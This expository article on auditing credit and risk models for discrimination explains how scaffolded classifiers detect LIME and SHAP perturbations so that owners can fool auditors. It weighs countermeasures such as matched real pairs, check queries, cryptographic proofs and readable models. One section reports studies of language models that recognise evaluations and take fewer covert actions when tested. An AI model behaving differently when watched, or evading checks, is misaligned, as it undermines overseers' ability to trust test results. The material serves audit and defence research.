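### An illustrative calculation

These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured how often model owners discriminate or how often they use a detector. Suppose that 20% of lenders' models rely on gender, and that a perturbation test flags 95% of those that have no detector and 5% of the models that don't rely on gender.

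Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models rely on gender and 800 don't. If no owner cheats, the test gives a clean result for 10 of the 200 and 760 of the 800. Of the 770 models with clean results, 10 rely on gender, so a clean result lowers the probability that a model relies on gender from 20% to about 1.3%.

Now suppose that, among owners whose models rely on gender, 30% use scaffolding, and that the test flags only 5% of scaffolded models, the same rate as for harmless ones.

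| Model | Number | Incriminating result | Clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on gender, no detector | 140 | 133 | 7 |
| Relies on gender, scaffolded | 60 | 3 | 57 |
| Ignores gender | 800 | 40 | 760 |

Of the 824 models with clean results, 64 rely on gender. A clean result therefore lowers the probability that a model relies on gender from 20% to about 7.8%, but that is still six times as high as the auditor would think if she assumed that nobody cheats.

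The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a result separately from the starting probability. It divides the probability of the result for a relying model by its probability for a harmless one. Without scaffolding, the ratio for a clean result is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. With scaffolding it is 0.32/0.95, or about 1/3. If *s* is the share of relying owners who use scaffolding, the ratios for the two results are

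$$\mathrm{LR}_{\text{clean}}=s+\frac{1-s}{19},\qquad \mathrm{LR}_{\text{incriminating}}=s+19\,(1-s).$$

| Relying owners who scaffold | Probability of reliance after a clean result | After an incriminating result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 83% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 82% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 82% |
| 30% | 7.8% | 77% |
| 60% | 13.4% | 67% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

A more accurate test would make a clean result only slightly stronger evidence, because scaffolded models would still pass. Even if the test flagged every relying model that had no detector and never flagged a harmless one, the probability that a model is a relying one after a clean result would be 7.0% instead of 7.8%. Adding a second test whose queries the detector also recognises would help just as little. If the two tests' errors were independent, two clean results would lower the probability to 7.0%, compared with 0.07% if no models were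 scaffolded.

The assumption that the test flags scaffolded models only 5% of the time is realistic for LIME on COMPAS but probably too pessimistic for SHAP, which still ranked race first for some defendants. If the test flagged half of the scaffolded models, the probability of reliance after a clean result would be 4.6%. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja say that even a few failed deceptions would be enough to raise the alarm. That is reasonable for SHAP with an ordinary background sample, because a feature that never changes the model's output gets an attribution of exactly zero.

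The share of owners who scaffold will probably depend on how regulators use the test. An owner gains nothing from building a detector if nobody runs LIME or SHAP on the model, but once approval depends on a clean result, every owner of a discriminatory model has a motive to build one. A low rate of cheating before the test becomes compulsory would therefore be poor evidence about the rate afterwards.

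### Why an incriminating result keeps more of its weight

In the example, the probability of reliance after an incriminating result is 83% without scaffolding and still 77% with it. Owners use detectors to make discriminatory models look harmless and have no reason to do the reverse, so scaffolding reduces the number of correct flags but leaves the 40 false ones unchanged. The likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 13.6, which remains strong evidence.

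Some incriminating results are conclusive about the model's outputs. Le Merrer and Trédan define an incoherent pair as two records that have the same permitted features but different decisions. A classifier that ignores the forbidden features can't produce such a pair, so finding one proves that the classifier uses them. Their example is a nightclub bouncer who turns away guests over 60 in fancy dress and blames the costume. He would be exposed if he turned away a 62-year-old but let in a 49-year-old in the same costume.

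Failing to find a pair proves much less than finding one. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 ordinary neural networks on German Credit and replaced features in each of 50 applicants' records with values from the other 49. The table shows how often this changed the decision. The last column, calculated from their percentages, gives the number of pairs an auditor would have to test for a 99% chance of finding at least one change.

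| Feature replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Foreign worker | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four together | 4.25% | 107 |

The reported sample sizes for a 99.9% chance of detecting a network's response to a feature range from 160 to 2,555 pairs. An auditor who tested 300 pairs for sex and marital status would have a 44% chance of finding nothing, even though these networks do respond to that feature.

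Strong discrimination is easier to find than weak discrimination. Suppose being a woman never helps an applicant, and the model approves 60% of men and 48% of otherwise identical women. Changing the gender then alters 12% of decisions, and an auditor needs about 37 pairs for a 99% chance of finding an altered decision. If the model approves 58.8% of the women instead, only 1.2% of decisions change and the auditor needs about 380 pairs.

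A scaffolded classifier can also produce incoherent pairs. Suppose the auditor submits a real woman's record, which the biased model rejects, and a copy in which only the gender differs. If the copy passes as real, the biased model approves it. If the detector recognises the copy, the innocuous model classifies it instead, and with a random harmless feature it approves about half of such copies. At least about half of these pairs would therefore be incoherent, because the two decisions differ. The indistinguishability argument does not apply to these pairs, because each includes a real record classified by the biased model.

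An owner who expected this test could try to defeat it. For a recognised copy, the model could change the gender back, check whether the restored record looks real, and return the biased model's decision on that record, so that both records get the same decision. This would work only if the other features reveal gender well enough for the detector to flag the mismatch.

An incriminating result can also be wrong, or prove less than it seems to. A model may ignore gender for every real applicant but respond to it on impossible records. If two records that differ only in gender get different outputs, but one of them is impossible, the auditor has shown only that gender can change the model's output. To show that it matters for real people, the auditor needs two plausible records. Explainers that use conditional Shapley values can also give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use at all.

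The auditor can also produce false alarms by trying too many settings. If ten independent versions of a test each flag 5% of harmless models, about 40% of harmless models will fail at least one version. She should choose her settings before she sees any results, or at least report the results for every setting she tried.

A model's owner is more likely to correct a false alarm than false reassurance. A lender wrongly accused of discrimination has good reason to ask for another test or show how its model works, but one that passed with a scaffolded classifier benefits from keeping quiet.

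### Objections to discounting a clean result

Most companies presumably don't commit the deliberate fraud that scaffolding requires, so a clean result isn't always worthless. If only 1% of the owners of discriminatory models scaffold them, a model that tests clean has a 1.5% probability of being discriminatory, almost the same as if none did. But the auditor needs to know how often companies cheat when their models are discriminatory, rather than how often companies cheat in general, and the owners of discriminatory models have the most to gain from it. The fraud also doesn't need the whole company's agreement. Carmichael and Scheirer describe the person who hides the model's behaviour as an adversary inside the organisation.

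The objection is much stronger when the people who run the test also want to know the answer. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A developer who uses SHAP to find faults in her own model has no reason to deceive herself, so the 1.3% figure fits her case. It would be naive to use that figure for a bank that has refused a loan, because the bank's interests are opposed to those of a customer who wants to challenge the refusal.

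Another objection is that a detector leaves traces in the code. Bordt and colleagues agree that a code review could in principle reveal some explicit attacks, and an owner who expects a review takes a much greater risk by scaffolding. However, the auditor in the lending case can't see the code. If a regulator can inspect it, a clean LIME result becomes more credible, but only because inspection makes scaffolding less likely.

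Honest models also behave oddly on off-distribution inputs, as Hase and colleagues argued, so odd outputs alone don't prove that an owner has cheated. This also makes clean results weaker evidence, because an honest model's outputs on impossible records may depend partly on accidents of training, which can hide a feature that affects its outputs for real people. In the example, the 5% of relying models that pass without a detector could include such cases. A detector is worse because it lets the owner choose the misleading outputs and keep them consistent across thousands of queries.

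### Positions on explanations after the fact

LIME and SHAP are post hoc methods, meaning that they explain a model after training and don't require its designer to make it understandable. Before anyone had built a scaffolded classifier, Lipton (2016) warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* against trusting such methods blindly, arguing that someone might optimise an algorithm, deliberately or not, to give plausible but misleading explanations. He compared this to hiring and college admissions, where appeals to virtues such as leadership or originality have often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

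Slack and colleagues attribute a stronger position to Lipton, that post hoc explanations can never definitively prove or disprove that a classifier is unfair. Scaffolding supports the claim that they cannot disprove it. The claim that they cannot prove it needs more care, because an incoherent pair of plausible records does prove that a model uses a forbidden feature. But that proof comes from the model's decisions on the two records, not from an explanation, and the auditor can find the pair without running LIME or SHAP.

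Slack and colleagues conclude only that existing explanation techniques are insufficient for establishing whether a classifier discriminates in sensitive applications, and they call for explanations that can withstand attack. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja are more optimistic and say that better sampling prevents the manipulation. Their results on COMPAS partly support this, but the failures on Communities and Crime show that the claim is too general. Better sampling would not be enough even if it defeated every scaffolded classifier, because an owner can also mislead explanations without a detector.

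In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that trying to explain black boxes perpetuates bad practice, and that designers should instead build models that people can understand directly. According to the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless its deployer can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. The survey predicts that this rule would make black boxes rare, if not absent, in high-stakes decisions.

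Rudin's proposal would make scaffolding much harder, because the auditor could read the model and see a detector and a second set of rules. She would still have to check that the lender uses the model it showed her. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research testing them in adversarial settings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) extends the case for interpretable design to language models. It accepts that post hoc methods can succeed in principle but argues that they come without a guarantee, because standard training doesn't prepare a model to support them.

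Bordt and colleagues base their own case on what explanations are for. People want explanations so that they can trust a system, challenge a decision or do better next time, and a false explanation serves none of these purposes. An expert who deals with the same people repeatedly has a reason to be truthful, because those people may stop trusting the expert after a false explanation. A bank that explains one refusal to one customer has much less reason to be truthful.

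They also show that a bank can look honest and still choose which explanation to give. For a typical black-box model on German Credit, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations (statements of what would have changed the decision) for each applicant, and the bank could give whichever was hardest to challenge. With SHAP, it could choose the background sample. In the earlier example of a lender that approves only men, a background sample of only women would change a woman's attribution for gender from −0.69 to zero, because the lender refuses all women.

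An auditor who runs SHAP herself can choose the background sample and the settings, which removes much of the bank's freedom. Bordt and colleagues reply that anyone who can query a model should ignore the owner's explanations and test its decisions directly, using an independent dataset of the examiner's choice. The choice of dataset matters because a scaffolded classifier would still use its innocuous model for any test records it recognised as artificial.

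Le Merrer and Trédan consider someone with even less power than this auditor, a user who receives a decision and an explanation from a company's server. In their attack, the company makes a discriminatory decision, then builds a harmless classifier that gives the same decision for this user and explains that classifier instead. They prove that nobody can detect this from a single explanation, and conclude that their results call into question the whole idea of explaining a model that someone else runs remotely. Their attack leaves the company's decisions unchanged and falsifies only the explanation, whereas a scaffolded classifier falsifies the outputs from which the auditor computes her own explanation. Both attacks work because a harmless model would have produced the same evidence.

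### Limits that apply to honest models

An auditor can misread an attribution even if the model's owner is honest. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. Completeness is what Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Linearity here means that if a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its effect were the whole model.

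Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. Suppose an auditor sees only the SHAP attributions for one person and wants to know whether the model's output changes when that person's age changes slightly. They prove that for sufficiently rich classes of models, including reasonably large neural networks, no rule based on those attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing, because models with identical attributions can behave arbitrarily differently on inputs close to that person's.

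A SHAP attribution of zero can be misread as meaning that the model ignores a feature. Suppose a credit score rises by one point for every year of age, and the average age in the background sample is 45. SHAP gives age an attribution of exactly zero for a 45-year-old, even though the score would be one point higher at 46. Bilodeau and colleagues found this kind of misreading in research on clinical trials, where a team took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

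The theorem describes a worst case for a single person. An auditor who explained the scores of many people of different ages would soon see that age matters. The proof also assumes that the feature can vary continuously near the person's value, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to features with more than a few distinct values. It therefore applies to age or the white share of a town's population, but not directly to gender recorded as 0 or 1. Attributions for a binary feature can still cancel out when it interacts with other features.

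Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers only attribution methods that are both complete and linear, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define the exact question and then answer it by querying the model many times. This is good advice for a model without a scaffold, because its outputs contain the answer that SHAP's summary has lost. But when a scaffolded classifier recognises a query as perturbed, its output doesn't contain the answer, so the indistinguishability argument also applies to direct querying with perturbed inputs.

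Explainers also disagree about models that aren't built to fool them. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Explanations can also vary between models that make the same prediction. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest on diabetes data. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for patients on whom the models agreed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses the term "Rashomon problem" for the underlying difficulty that even an explanation that is faithful to its model can be arbitrary.

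These results make it hard to justify figures such as the 95% and 5% in the example. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) cites evidence that the faithfulness of importance measures depends on the task and the model. An auditor who measured her test's error rates on one lender's neural network could not assume the same rates for another lender's random forest. She would need to measure them on models like the one under audit, and even then the rates would apply only to models without a detector.

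### Language models that recognise evaluations

Safety tests of large language models face a related problem, because the models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as tests or real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found evidence that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation. According to the International AI Safety Report published in February 2026, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

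Good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use, either for a scaffolded classifier or for a language model that recognises evaluations, and running more tests of a recognisable kind does little to show whether it will. But a scaffolded classifier has a detector because its owner built one, whereas a language model can learn to recognise evaluations during training without anyone intending it. A language model may also recognise an evaluation without changing its behaviour, so researchers have to measure the effect of recognition separately. A developer who did not intend the model to behave differently in tests may be as keen as the regulator to find out whether it does and, unlike the auditor in the lending case, can examine the model's internal workings.

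## Audit checks that do not rest on perturbed inputs

A detector protects a model's owner only while the auditor relies on artificial records. The auditor can also count decisions about real people, inspect the model's internals, or demand a mathematical proof about the model. An owner can cheat on these checks too, but often only by making fewer biased decisions or running a greater risk of exposure.

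### Counting real decisions

The simplest check uses the demographic parity ratio. If the model approves a share *p*₁ of one group and a larger share *p*₂ of the other, then

$$\text{demographic parity ratio}=\frac{p_1}{p_2},\qquad \text{demographic parity gap}=p_2-p_1.$$

When the groups fare equally, the ratio is 1 and the gap is 0. The biased models that Slack and colleagues built have a ratio of 0.

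Their scaffolded versions would score slightly higher, because the innocuous model classifies the false alarms, the real inputs mistaken for perturbed ones. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja measured a false-alarm rate of 20.2% for SHAP on COMPAS. At that rate, if the innocuous model follows a random feature and false alarms are equally common in both groups, about 10% of African-American defendants and 90% of the others would get a low-risk rating, a ratio of 0.11. An auditor who looked at 20 real decisions from each group would find, on average, about two low-risk ratings among African-American defendants and 18 among the others, so she would see the disparity even if LIME gave race an attribution of zero.

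For the count, she needs real decisions, or real records that she can submit, and each person's race or gender. As with CAD-Detect, the lender must not choose the records. On Communities and Crime, she would first have to group the towns by the share of their residents who are white, and the result would depend on the cutoff she chose.

### Two lenders with the same disparity

A lender can reply that its model does not use race as an input and that the groups differ in some other way. A ratio can't disprove this, which is one reason auditors wanted explanations.

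Suppose 100 people from each of two racial groups, A and B, apply for loans. In group A, 80 live in the north of the city and 20 in the south. In group B, the numbers are reversed. In both districts, each group has 20% low-income, 60% middle-income and 20% high-income applicants. The "district lender" approves everyone who lives in the north. The "race lender" ignores the district and approves members of group A with middle or high incomes, but only high-income members of group B.

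| | District lender | Race lender |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 80 | 80 |
| Approved in group B | 20 | 20 |
| Demographic parity ratio | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Matched pairs with different decisions | 0 of 40 | 24 of 40 |

The ratio is the same for both lenders, although only one of them uses race. But it shows that both have very unequal effects, which may be unlawful in itself, so a count can be enough for an auditor checking only for unequal effects.

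### Matched pairs of real applicants

The two lenders differ in the last row of the table. The auditor pairs each of the 20 members of group B in the north with a member of group A who has the same district and income, and pairs each of the 20 members of group A in the south with a member of group B in the same way. The district lender treats both people alike in every pair, while the race lender treats them differently in the 24 pairs with middle incomes.

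These are incoherent pairs in Le Merrer and Trédan's sense, but each consists of two real people instead of a person and an altered copy, so a detector has no artificial record to recognise.

In this example, the race lender can pass the matched-pair test only by treating matched people equally. Its detector could flag people whose race is unusual for their district and send them to an innocuous model that approves applicants with high incomes everywhere and those with middle incomes only in the north. Both people in each of the 40 pairs would then get the same decision. But the flagged people are real applicants, and 24 of the 200 would get a different decision from the one the biased model would have given. The combined model would treat every applicant exactly as a model that never read race would, and the ratio would rise from 0.25 to 0.47.

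The test has fewer pairs to compare as race and district become more closely linked. If the usual link holds for 90% of people instead of 80%, only 20 pairs remain. If it holds for everyone, there are no pairs, and the auditor can't tell the two lenders apart, for the same reason that explainers restricted to realistic inputs can't.

With many features, exact matches are rare even when no two features are closely linked. Among the 1,000 applicants in German Credit, few will match on every other detail. The auditor would have to accept near matches, and a small difference in income or savings might explain a difference in the decisions. If she works from past decisions, she may also lack information that the lender used, such as an applicant's payment history with the same bank.

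### Answers changed for the audit

The detector in a scaffolded classifier recognises artificial records, but some owners can recognise the auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta monitored the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements before the regulators could find them.

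An owner who knows which records belong to an audit needs to change very few answers. Godinot and colleagues prove that to bring a demographic parity gap of *d* down to a permitted level ε, the owner has to change at least

$$m\ge(d-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}$$

answers, where *n*ₘᵢₙ is the number of audit records from the smaller group. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 48% of women, the regulator allows a gap of five points, and the audit uses 200 records from each group. Changing 14 of the 400 answers is enough. If the lender exceeded the limit by only one point, two changes would do.

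The auditor can plant check queries, which are records whose true answers she already knows. If the owner changes *m* of *n* answers and fails to recognise a check query with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *k* check queries exposes the change is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{q\,m}{n}\right)^{k}.$$

With 14 changes among 400 answers and *q* = 0.8, an auditor catches the lender 13% of the time with five check queries and 76% of the time with 50. The records should not come from a public dataset, because *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* shows that a platform can easily fool a regulator whose prior knowledge is public.

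Real applications make good check queries. The auditor can collect decisions from customers and resubmit their applications. A lender can look up a repeated application in its files and return the earlier decision, but doing so confirms how it treated a real person. If the audit consists only of repeated applications, the lender can't change any answer without contradicting a decision that a customer already has. The auditor still has to make sure that the customers who cooperate are typical.

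Replaying applications doesn't by itself reveal a scaffold, because a scaffolded classifier gives a real record the same answer whoever submits it, so the answers won't conflict. Replaying does give the auditor a set of genuine decisions, which she can count and match.

Godinot and colleagues also propose hiding the audit records among a larger set:

1. The auditor and the owner agree on a long list of candidate records.
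2. The owner runs the model on all of them and fixes the answers.
3. The auditor draws her audit records at random from the list and fetches their answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the owner from learning which entries she fetched.

The owner now has to change answers across the whole list. In experiments that used half of the list for the audit, the chance of detection often roughly doubled. The gain is smaller than the number of extra changes suggests, because detection depends on the share of answers changed. That share rises only because the owner needs a safety margin in case the random draw is unfavourable. An owner willing to risk failing could change fewer answers. On a hate-speech dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the records, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 check queries.

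Hiding which records the auditor fetches would not stop the scaffolded classifier from fooling LIME, because the classifier would recognise any perturbed inputs in the list and give innocuous answers to all of them.

### Access to code, weights and training data

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares query-only access with two other kinds. White-box access lets the auditor examine a model's weights and internal calculations, and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers source code, documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

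One of their objections to black-box audits applies directly to scaffolding. An auditor who can only send queries can't study a system's components, such as input filters, separately. With access to the code, she could bypass the detector and send LIME's perturbed inputs straight to the biased model. In the COMPAS example from Slack and colleagues, the attribution for race would go from 0.0 back to −0.42.

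However, the code may not contain a separate detector. Xin and colleagues mention that an owner could retrain one model on real records and artificial ones labelled with the outputs the owner wants, though this gives less control over the result. An inspector would then find a single ordinary model, as with Makrut. The inspector would learn more from the training data, because it would include people who never existed, but only if the owner handed over the data actually used to train the model.

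Weights are harder to interpret, and Casper and colleagues accept that methods for finding out what a network represents are imperfect. Their example is a chatbot that may flatter users according to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the chatbot's internal states whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be good evidence against such flattery. The same test would rarely clear a lender's model of using race, because incomes and addresses reveal something about race even if the model doesn't use it.

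An auditor can more simply check whether the deployed model receives the sensitive feature at all. A lender that says its model ignores gender can remove gender from the model's inputs, and an auditor who could trace the data from the application form to the decision could confirm the removal. The model could then discriminate by gender only through features that stand in for it, and the auditor could look for their effects in the outcome statistics.

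*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box audits. It argues that query access is the minimum an informative audit needs, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and gives results guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. The guarantee holds for real records if the audited system is the one in use, but a scaffolded classifier's outputs on perturbed inputs do not show how it decides on real applicants.

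Companies object that deeper access endangers their trade secrets. In a 2021 submission on the EU's draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. They propose protecting trade secrets with remote interfaces that let auditors run their analyses without copying the weights, secure rooms on the company's premises, and confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. They cite nuclear inspection as one precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit facilities in person.

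### Proofs about a model that stays secret

An auditor can use cryptography to check some facts about a model without seeing it. The method starts with a commitment, in which the lender puts the model's weights and a random number through a function and publishes the short string it returns. Nobody can recover the weights from the string, and the lender can't later produce different weights that fit it.

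The other part is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement about the hidden weights is true without revealing anything else about them. The lender could prove, for instance, that the committed model returns a refusal for a particular application. If the lender had to attach such a proof to every decision, it couldn't have one model approved and then use another.

That kind of switch exploits a serious gap in ordinary audits. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds that a larger audit and a stricter tolerance reduce the room for manipulation after an audit but do not eliminate it. A commitment addresses the substitution but doesn't expose a scaffold, because a scaffolded classifier *e* is a single model that behaves in two ways, and a lender can commit to all of it.

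*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which a bank commits to its model and then gives each customer a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that it computed the explanation correctly. The bank can't pick convenient perturbed inputs, because these depend on random numbers from both the customer and the bank. For small neural networks and 300 perturbed inputs per explanation, making a proof with standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it about 0.12 seconds.

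If the bank had committed to a scaffolded classifier, LIME would run correctly and the customer would receive a false explanation with a valid proof. Yadav and colleagues say that their system can't prevent manipulation that corrupts the model itself. The system does assume that the model's architecture is public, so a bank that claimed to use a small network couldn't attach a random forest as a detector, but it could still train the network to treat perturbed inputs differently.

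*FairProof* certifies the decision instead of an explanation. For an applicant with record *x*\*, the system of Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, finds a radius ε such that

$$\lVert x_{-s}-x^{*}_{-s}\rVert\le\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad h(x)=h(x^{*}),$$

where the subscript −*s* means that the sensitive features are left out of the distance. Everyone whose other features lie within the radius gets the same decision, whatever their race or gender.

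The certificate covers every possible record within the radius, not just a sample, so a detector that recognises some of them does not help the classifier pass. If a scaffolded classifier refuses a woman and approves a real man with a similar record, the certified radius around hers must be smaller than the distance between the two.

A small radius doesn't prove discrimination, because the decision also has to stay the same when the other features change slightly. An applicant close to the cutoff therefore gets a small radius even from a model that ignores gender. A model that decides by district can have a large radius for most applicants and still have unequal effects. The method works for fully connected networks with a common type of unit, and on German Credit it took about 1.17 minutes per applicant.

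A regulator may prefer a proof about a whole population, but several systems prove only that a hidden model is accurate or fair on the records in an audit dataset. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, show that an owner who sees the audit data in advance can prepare a model that does well on those records and badly on others. One such model had an accuracy of over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new records from the same distribution. They found six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable.

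This resembles scaffolding, except that the model behaves well on known real records rather than perturbed ones. In both cases the cryptography works as intended, but the proof concerns the wrong inputs. Luck and colleagues recommend test data that are independent of the model and its training data. In practice, the owner should commit to the model before seeing the audit records, and the auditor should draw new records for each audit.

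*FairZK* (2025) calculates bounds on a model's fairness from its weights and summary information about the inputs, so it doesn't need a fixed audit dataset. It also proves that the calculation is correct. A proof for a model with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds, so model size is becoming less of an obstacle. But the bounds are cautious estimates, so a fair model may not always get a reassuring result.

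### Models simple enough to read

Xin and colleagues advise using a black box with explanation tools only where accuracy is critical and the need for interpretation is fairly low. Elsewhere they suggest readable models, such as generalised additive models (GAMs). In its basic form, a GAM's score is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature:

$$h(x)=g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots+g_d(x_d).$$

In a model that includes race and has no term that depends on more than one feature, changing race moves the score by the same amount for every record, real or artificial. The model therefore can't switch off the effect of race when the other features don't fit together. The owner could still make the score drop sharply at fractional ages, so that every LIME query with such an age got the same decision. But an auditor who read the model's curve for age would see the dips.

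A GAM can also help an auditor who has only query access. Xin and colleagues suggest fitting one to the black box and comparing its curves with the partial dependence plots, since a discrepancy may be a reason to suspect an attack. The auditor should fit the GAM on real records, so that the biased model supplies most of the outputs. The GAM should then pick up an effect of race that the manipulated plot hides. Like matched pairs, this check fails when race coincides with another feature.

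### What regulators ask for

US insurance regulators still give explanation tools an important role. Xin and colleagues report that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' white paper on reviewing predictive models dealt mainly with generalised linear models in its 2020 version and added random forests and other tree-based models in 2022. The white paper recommends that insurers using such models in rate filings provide variable importance plots, plot how each variable relates to the predicted outcome, and give a rational explanation for the relationship.

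An insurer could meet both requests with partial dependence and permutation importance, which a detector can fool. The white paper also suggests that regulators obtain a correlation matrix for all the variables. They could use it to see where perturbed inputs are likely to look strange, but low correlations shouldn't reassure them, because many weak correlations can be enough for the attack to work.

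California's rules for private car insurance require three mandatory rating variables to carry more weight in the price than the optional ones. Xin and colleagues warn that an insurer could use their method to hide how much an optional variable matters and so appear to comply.

According to the same paper, the European insurance supervisor, EIOPA, described three approaches in 2021. Insurers can use a readable model, use a black box only to find useful features for a readable model, or use a black box with explanation tools. The regulator depends on explanations of the pricing model only in the third approach.

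European law also gives people some claim to explanations, though its extent is disputed. Some lawyers read a right to explanation into the General Data Protection Regulation, but Xin and colleagues note that people still debate whether this right exists in law and whether it is feasible. Casper and colleagues add that an explanation may entitle a person to a remedy, so a false explanation can make someone lose a valid claim.

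Godinot and colleagues describe the EU's AI Act, Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act as part of a move towards mandatory external assessment of high-risk systems. New York City requires outside bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions. An outside assessor who independently chooses real records can count and match the decisions on them without using LIME or SHAP.
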